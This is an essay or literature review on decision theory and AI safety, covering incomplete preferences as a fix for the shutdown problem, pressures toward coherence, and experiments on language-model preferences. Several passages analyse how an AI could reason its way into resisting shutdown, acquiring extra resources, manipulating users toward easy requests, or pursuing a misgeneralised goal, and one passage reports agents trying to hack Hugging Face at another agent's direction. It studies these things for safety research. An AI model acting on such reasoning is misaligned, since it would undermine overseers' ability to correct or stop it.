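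Thornley now accepts that the agent's preferences will be complete in practice. Given some further conditions, an agent that thinks its life could be any length adds up its expected utility for each length, ignoring how probable that length is. For example, suppose it can add $1 to its user's bank account today, or make an investment that adds $3 tomorrow but nothing if shutdown comes first. If it gives both lengths equal weight, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so it invests. It would invest even if shutdown were 99% likely to come first, unless training had made it give longer lives less weight.

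Such an agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. This is a better answer to Wentworth than arguing that everything the agent does will still show gaps in its preferences, because complete preferences are dangerous here only if they give the agent a reason to give something up to delay shutdown. It also weakens premise 4 of the coherence argument, because the agent can pursue a goal competently without the usual tendency to resist shutdown.

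### Binding oneself before awareness grows

Thornley expects agents with gaps in their preferences to avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. But an agent may have chosen its plan only because it overlooked something. Petersen leaves this problem to *Open-minded updatelessness*, which compares closed-minded and open-minded agents. When a closed-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it keeps to its plan, whereas an open-minded agent revises its prior and switches to whichever available policy now seems to have been best from the start.

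The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Alice's opponent can predict exactly how she will respond to anything they do. If she would drive straight on whatever happens, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when the opponent doesn't, the opponent drives straight on and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. Alice commits herself to driving straight on, but the opponent doesn't swerve, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are reckless and never swerve. Her expected utilities now depend on the prior probability she thinks she should have given to a reckless opponent:

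| Prior probability of a reckless opponent | Always drive straight on | Swerve if the opponent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 |

If this probability is above 10%, an open-minded Alice swerves. A closed-minded Alice drives straight on and crashes if the opponent is reckless.

Alice has a reason to bind herself because a normal opponent can exploit her open-mindedness. By driving straight on, the opponent can make her think of reckless drivers, so that she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. This wouldn't work if she were closed-minded. As a compromise, she could revise her plans only when being willing to do so wouldn't make her exploitable. But in this game, the compromise also requires her to drive straight on, and she crashes if the opponent is reckless.

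*Open-minded updatelessness* shows that no approach can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the agent's revised prior, and it favours optimality. An open-minded agent might still decide to bind itself later because reconsidering its plans takes too much computation, because other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict and so take its commitments more seriously, or because it expects to develop beliefs or preferences that it now rejects.

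Designers who want the gaps in an AI's preferences to last might want to fix those preferences but let its plans change. An AI that stays neutral about how long it lives can apply the same rule when it discovers a new way to avoid shutdown. But if it committed to finishing a two-day job before it knew about the shutdown button, that commitment could lead it to avoid shutdown. *Open-minded updatelessness* does not settle whether agents should also be open-minded about their values.

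### Recent alternatives and objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether designers need to go this far. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI with complete preferences might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes the request as a sign that continuing would be disastrous. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, so it doesn't rule this out. However, Thornley offers the proposal as a further safeguard in case training fails to produce an AI that cares about such requests. Thorstad's argument makes this failure seem less likely, but doesn't show that the safeguard would be useless if training did fail.

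Thorstad also argues that neutrality makes agents less useful. In experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, simulated agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. A fully neutral agent is as likely to let the game end early as to extend it, no matter how many coins it could collect in the extra time. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be richer if you hadn't paid. That argument leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

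Thornley anticipates this kind of objection. The tax argument fails because people would rather pay and stay free than keep their money and go to jail, but a neutral agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths. So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own preferences, though its users may still be worse off. For example, if a flat battery counted as shutdown, a neutral cleaning robot wouldn't stop work to recharge unless its training had given it some other reason to.

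*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses incomplete preferences for a different purpose, arguing that AI systems should allow for gaps in people's preferences. Developers often train an AI by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to pick one may pick differently the next time, and an AI that doesn't allow for such gaps may conclude that the person is irrational.

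For shutdown itself, they abandon continuity instead of completeness. Their AI gives obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at its task can outweigh disobeying. This doesn't rely on gaps between lives of different lengths, so trammelling can't undermine it. But the AI might give up all its useful work to make disobedience very slightly less likely, much as Bales's agent would pay a penny to reduce a risk by any amount. Designers would have to prevent this, perhaps by having the AI ignore risks below a certain size.

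## What competence and training push AI systems toward

Rationality may allow an AI to have gaps in its preferences, but the way people build AI could still remove them. If developers keep repairing, retraining or replacing systems that waste what they value, the remaining systems may come to resemble expected utility maximizers.

### Grace's pressure toward coherence

Grace describes three ways losses might make AI systems more coherent. A system might reform its own preferences, its developers or training might reform them, or coherent systems might outcompete the rest.

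AI Impacts lists four conditions for a system to reform itself. The system must be able to detect the flaw, face a realistic chance of loss large enough to make the flaw a priority, be motivated by the prospect of loss to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. The third condition can fail even when the loss is obvious. A system that has paid to trade in a circle might conclude that losing the money was good, since it approved of every trade.

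Grace describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at first and can't attend the morning classes. As Shah pointed out, some utility function fits any behaviour, including this sequence. But if the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

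The conditions are harder to meet when a loss comes from a possibility the system has overlooked. Compare the academic who pays three dollars to trade contracts in a circle with the job candidate who accepts an offer because it has never occurred to them to negotiate:

| Condition | The academic | The candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Can they detect the flaw? | Yes, by comparing what they have with what they started with | Only after something makes them aware of negotiation |
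| Is the loss large enough to act on? | They can add up the fees | They cannot estimate it in advance |
| Does the loss give them a reason to change their preferences? | Yes, because the cycle is costing them money | No, because their preferences were already coherent |

When the candidate finally learns about negotiation, they have reason to look for more options next time. Losses like this push agents toward greater awareness of their options rather than toward coherence. Losses from cyclic preferences are an exception, because transitive preferences would have saved the academic three dollars even if the academic had foreseen none of the offers.

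The pressure toward complete preferences is weaker. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, and expects it to settle on a single price, such as twelve. If it buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls and sells it for ten, it has lost five, which gives it a reason to change something. But it could keep its range of prices and follow Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than an option it has turned down. It would then refuse to sell the red ball for ten blue balls after giving up fifteen, which prevents the loss without completing its preferences.

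Training and competition can change a system's behaviour without the system detecting anything. A training process that scores results will penalize a bad result that nobody foresaw, if it happens during training. But the process will favour any behaviour that scores better, including caution or a wider search for options, and not coherence in particular.

Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are. People still violate independence in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but Grace notes that this is weak evidence about machines, because computers have sometimes quickly gained abilities that took humans that long to develop.

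### The cost of maximizing

Coherence also takes computation. Camara (2022), cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), showed that an agent can work out in a reasonable time which choices satisfy the axioms for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others.

The difficulty comes from choices whose values depend on one another. Suppose you are packing for a trip and have 40 things you might take. If the value of each is independent of the others, you can make 40 separate decisions. But a torch is useless without batteries, and if values can depend on one another in any way, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations to compare, or about 1.1 trillion. Sometimes a shortcut avoids checking them all, but often none is known.

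An agent in this position can approximate, and so violate the axioms occasionally. Or it can satisfy them exactly by using a simpler utility function, such as one that values each item separately, but then it risks packing the torch without the batteries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that maximizing expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources. Levine likewise calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical theory.

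Coherence takes more computation as an agent becomes aware of more possibilities, because each new item it thinks of doubles the number of combinations. An agent with a fixed amount of computation may have to choose between considering more possibilities and being more precisely coherent about those it already considers. In a large world, considering more possibilities could easily be more useful.

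### What good performance requires an agent to know

Selection theorems infer something about an agent's internal structure from the fact that it performs well. Levine explains one by Richens and Everitt, about agents that keep performing well when someone changes how their environment works. Suppose treatment A works only on patients of type 1 and treatment B only on type 2. The agent can't see a patient's type, but it knows how common each type is. If B cures 60% of type 2 patients, and the agent switches from B to A once 40% of patients are type 1, it must be treating A as a cure for 90% of type 1 patients, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.6. Repeating this method recovers an approximate model of causes and effects from the agent's choices.

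This theorem assumes that the agent's utility function is known and that someone tells the agent about every change to the environment. It therefore shows what an agent must know to handle changes it is told about, but not how it would handle a change it had never considered.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results that require only good performance on average. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Its regret is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. If the event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent backs the wrong side with probability w, its chance of winning is 0.8 − 0.6w, so its regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 3% on such bets therefore backs the wrong side 4% of the time. If the event had a probability of 0.51, an agent with the same regret would back the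 wrong side 76% of the time. Good performance therefore requires an agent to make distinctions only where they matter to its score.

The same reasoning shows that some agents need memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent that can't remember which history occurred must bet the same way in both cases, which gives it an average regret of 37.5% however it bets. Any agent with a lower average regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

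Nayebi assumes an environment with finitely many states, actions and observations, and a specified set of tests. Nayebi stresses that different tests require different internal structure, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test. If none of the tests involves hail, an agent with no concept of hail can have zero regret. The agent may not know the full list of tests, but whoever applies the theorem must specify it, so the theorem still describes a small world.

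We also learn more from the theorems about beliefs than about preferences. Each bet has a better side, and the agent's goal is always to win. Training on such bets could narrow the range of an agent's credences. If an event has a probability of 0.65 and the agent's credence ranges from 0.6 to 0.7, the agent might bet on the event rather than on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, and incur a regret of 7%. Repeated scoring would discourage this. But an agent could choose the better side of every bet and still have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

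### Forced choices between outcomes

Experiments on language models test preferences more directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the models' answers.

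Random answers would produce a preference cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets. Larger models also assigned lotteries values closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

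This is good evidence of transitivity, but weaker evidence of completeness. The researchers took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but their format didn't let a model decline to choose. A model with a preferential gap would therefore look indifferent if it picked at random, or look as if it had a preference if it always picked the same option.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) shows how much the answer format can matter. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when the scale included a neutral midpoint. That answer could express indifference, a preferential gap, or a learned habit of avoiding offensive comparisons. Slightly improving one option could help to distinguish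 these, for instance by asking whether GPT-4o still had no preference between saving ten people in one country and eleven in another.

Models also tend to fill gaps in other people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers described someone's incomplete preferences to four models and asked which of two items the person would prefer. For almost every pair that the description left incomparable, the models answered as if one feature took absolute priority over the rest. Adding an explicit "undetermined" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a Claude 4.5 model began choosing it even when the description determined the answer.

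The gaps are not always filled consistently, either. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one mug and $20 for another should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could summarize them accurately.

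### Adding an option

An expected utility maximizer that prefers A to B will not switch to B because someone adds a third option that is worse than both. Many experiments test a stronger condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change the odds of choosing A over B. This condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

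The stronger condition isn't always reasonable. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) mentions the classic example of a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, the commuter may still drive half the time and split the other half evenly between the buses, so the odds of driving over taking the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Mahtani's coin example has the same structure, since the chance of heads stays the same when someone discovers a second design for tails. A system that never changed its odds would get both cases wrong.

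In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investments described by expected return and risk. They avoided this problem by then adding a third investment that was strictly dominated, so nobody should want it. Every model scored a perfect 1 for respecting dominance, and scores for transitivity ranged from 0.86 to 1. But scores for keeping the same odds of choosing one original investment over the other ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable while the strength of their preferences changed, so the effect matters most when two options are nearly tied.

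Buchanan and Foster also report near-perfect "completeness" for most of the models, but they measure only whether a model answers with one of the letters offered, so a model whose preferences had gaps everywhere could score 1. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to systems that reason before they choose.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports similar shifts in classification, where one option is correct. The researchers added options one at a time, and the odds between the correct answer and a fixed rival changed in both models they tested. In 22 to 38% of the errors, the correct answer would have beaten each of the other options in a separate comparison. The researchers did not control how similar the new options were to the old ones, so some of the shifts may be reasonable, like the commuter's response to the blue bus.

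### Preferences that do not motivate

Even consistent choices may be a poor guide to what a model will work towards. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

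A panel of language models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was done for. Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models doing the work could do better, since work done after an explicit instruction to make an effort won 76.8%. Consequences could also affect the quality of their work. When success would fund something harmful, it won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated cause.

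The models may have doubted that the sponsor was real, or treated good writing as their job regardless of the prize. Either way, the utility function that fitted their choices did not predict their effort. This is evidence against premise 4's inference from coherent choices alone to goal-directedness.

### Consistency over long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail in the same way each time. They divide error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance. Suppose the correct result is 0 and an AI makes four attempts. Using squared error, three possible patterns are:

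| Results | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 3, −1, 3, −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first row. Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each. The share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even among attempts at the same science question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones.

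Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were equally or less consistent. In a separate experiment, models learned to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, as if the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

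These results count against the idea that scale alone makes AI coherent, but they concern the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. A system can become less consistent in its failures while failing less often. Levine reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. Variance also isn't a direct measure of incoherent preferences. A system with a single clear goal could fail in many different ways because the task is hard, and one with a preferential gap could vary its choices without making a mistake.

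### Training agents to have gaps

Developers can also deliberately train for gaps. In the coin-collecting experiments that Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of game. For example, if each repetition cut the reward by 10%, an agent that always chose the longer game would soon earn more by varying its choice. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible at each length and chose between lengths almost at random.

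The reward teaches agents to keep varying the length even when one length offers an extra coin. An agent with a preferential gap would behave this way, but an indifferent agent would not. One can still describe such an agent as maximizing its total reward over the whole series of games, but the experiment shows that training with a numerical reward need not produce complete preferences over the individual outcomes that people care about.

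### What a test of awareness growth would need

None of these experiments involves awareness growth. Mazeika's and Zhou's teams wrote their lists of outcomes in advance, and Cullen's agents trained in the worlds where they would later act. Buchanan and Foster came closest by adding an option, but they started a new session for every question, so no model evaluated two investments and was then shown a third.

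A more direct test could use the data centre whose power use has suddenly risen. Researchers would ask a model how likely it is that faulty cooling or extra work by legitimate users caused the rise. Later in the same conversation, they would mention a possible intruder, without giving any evidence, and ask again. They could compare the answers with those of a copy that was given all three explanations at the start, and check whether the revised beliefs led to choices the model could recognize as dominated.

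Such a test would be hard to interpret. A language model has probably read about intruders, even if it doesn't think of them when it considers the power use. Mentioning an intruder also suggests that someone has a reason to suspect one. Researchers could partly control for that suggestion by mentioning an explanation the model had already listed, to see how much a mention alone changes its answers.

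### Goals without complete preferences

An AI can seek resources even if it has preferential gaps. Suppose it is looking for treatments for two diseases and can't settle how important each one is. It gives the first disease a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second disease the rest. It has ten computers, each of which contributes one unit of progress on either disease, and it can acquire ten more at a cost of two units:

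| Plan | Value if the first disease has a weight of 0.3 | Value if it has a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ten computers, work on the first disease | 3 | 7 |
| Keep ten computers, work on the second disease | 7 | 3 |
| Acquire ten more, work on the first disease | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Acquire ten more, work on the second disease | 12.6 | 5.4 |

Acquiring more computers is better at every weight, whichever disease the AI works on. If the AI follows the maximality rule, we can't predict which disease it will choose, but we can predict that it will acquire the computers. Shutdown would be worth 0 at every weight, so the AI also has a reason to resist it. Thornley's proposal avoids this only by placing the gaps in the AI's preferences between lives of different lengths, and gaps elsewhere would not remove that reason.

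Unawareness can weaken the AI's reason to acquire computers. If the AI has little idea what acquiring them would lead to, the consequences may be bad according to some of the valuations it accepts, and then it has no preference between acquiring computers and not acquiring them.

But unawareness can make resources more attractive. Suppose the AI assigns a one in four chance to soon discovering a use for its computers worth five times as much as its present work. Keeping two computers free then has an expected value of 0.25 × 2 × 5 = 2.5, compared with 2 for using them now. Similar reasoning could lead the AI to avoid shutdown, since it can't use a discovery once switched off. It could also lead the AI to consult people who may have thought of something it has missed, or to avoid actions it can't reverse.

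Some goal-directed agents value information for its own sake. Levine describes a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. The agent scores each plan by how surprising it expects the results to be under that distribution, minus the information it expects to gain, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. Suppose its goal gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Staying in a warm room scores 0.15. Opening a door that reveals a warm room 80% of the time and a cold one 20% of the time has an expected surprise of 0.786 bits but yields 0.722 bits of information, so it scores about 0.064. The agent opens the door, although an agent that cared only about warmth would stay where it was. This agent values only information about possibilities already in its model, so if the model left out hail, its curiosity would not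 by itself lead it to think of hail.

Training can also produce goals independently of coherence theorems. Levine points out that reinforcement learning gives training an explicit objective by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward. The agent may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. Agents can also take on goals from instructions. Levine reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents tried to hack the website Hugging Face because another AI agent had given them that goal. Observers could identify the goal without checking whether the agents' preferences were complete.

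Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers could limit such goals to particular tasks by giving an assistant complete preferences within each task but not across tasks. The assistant could then pursue each request competently without trying to influence which request came next. By contrast, if an assistant is rewarded for doing whatever its user asks at the time and adds up its rewards across tasks, it has a reason to persuade the user to make easy requests when those earn 10 points and hard ones earn 4.

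Training also leaves open what an AI will want in situations it has never met. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers a new situation that shares no states with training. Suppose a reward function fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice in the new situation, where a farsighted agent could instead remain in any of ten other states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those states gives a function that fits the training equally well but favours avoiding shutdown. So for each function that favours shutdown, at least ten favour avoiding it. This does not show that training is equally likely to produce each function. Developers could rule out many of the dangerous functions by including shutdown in training, but only in the kinds of situation they had thought of.
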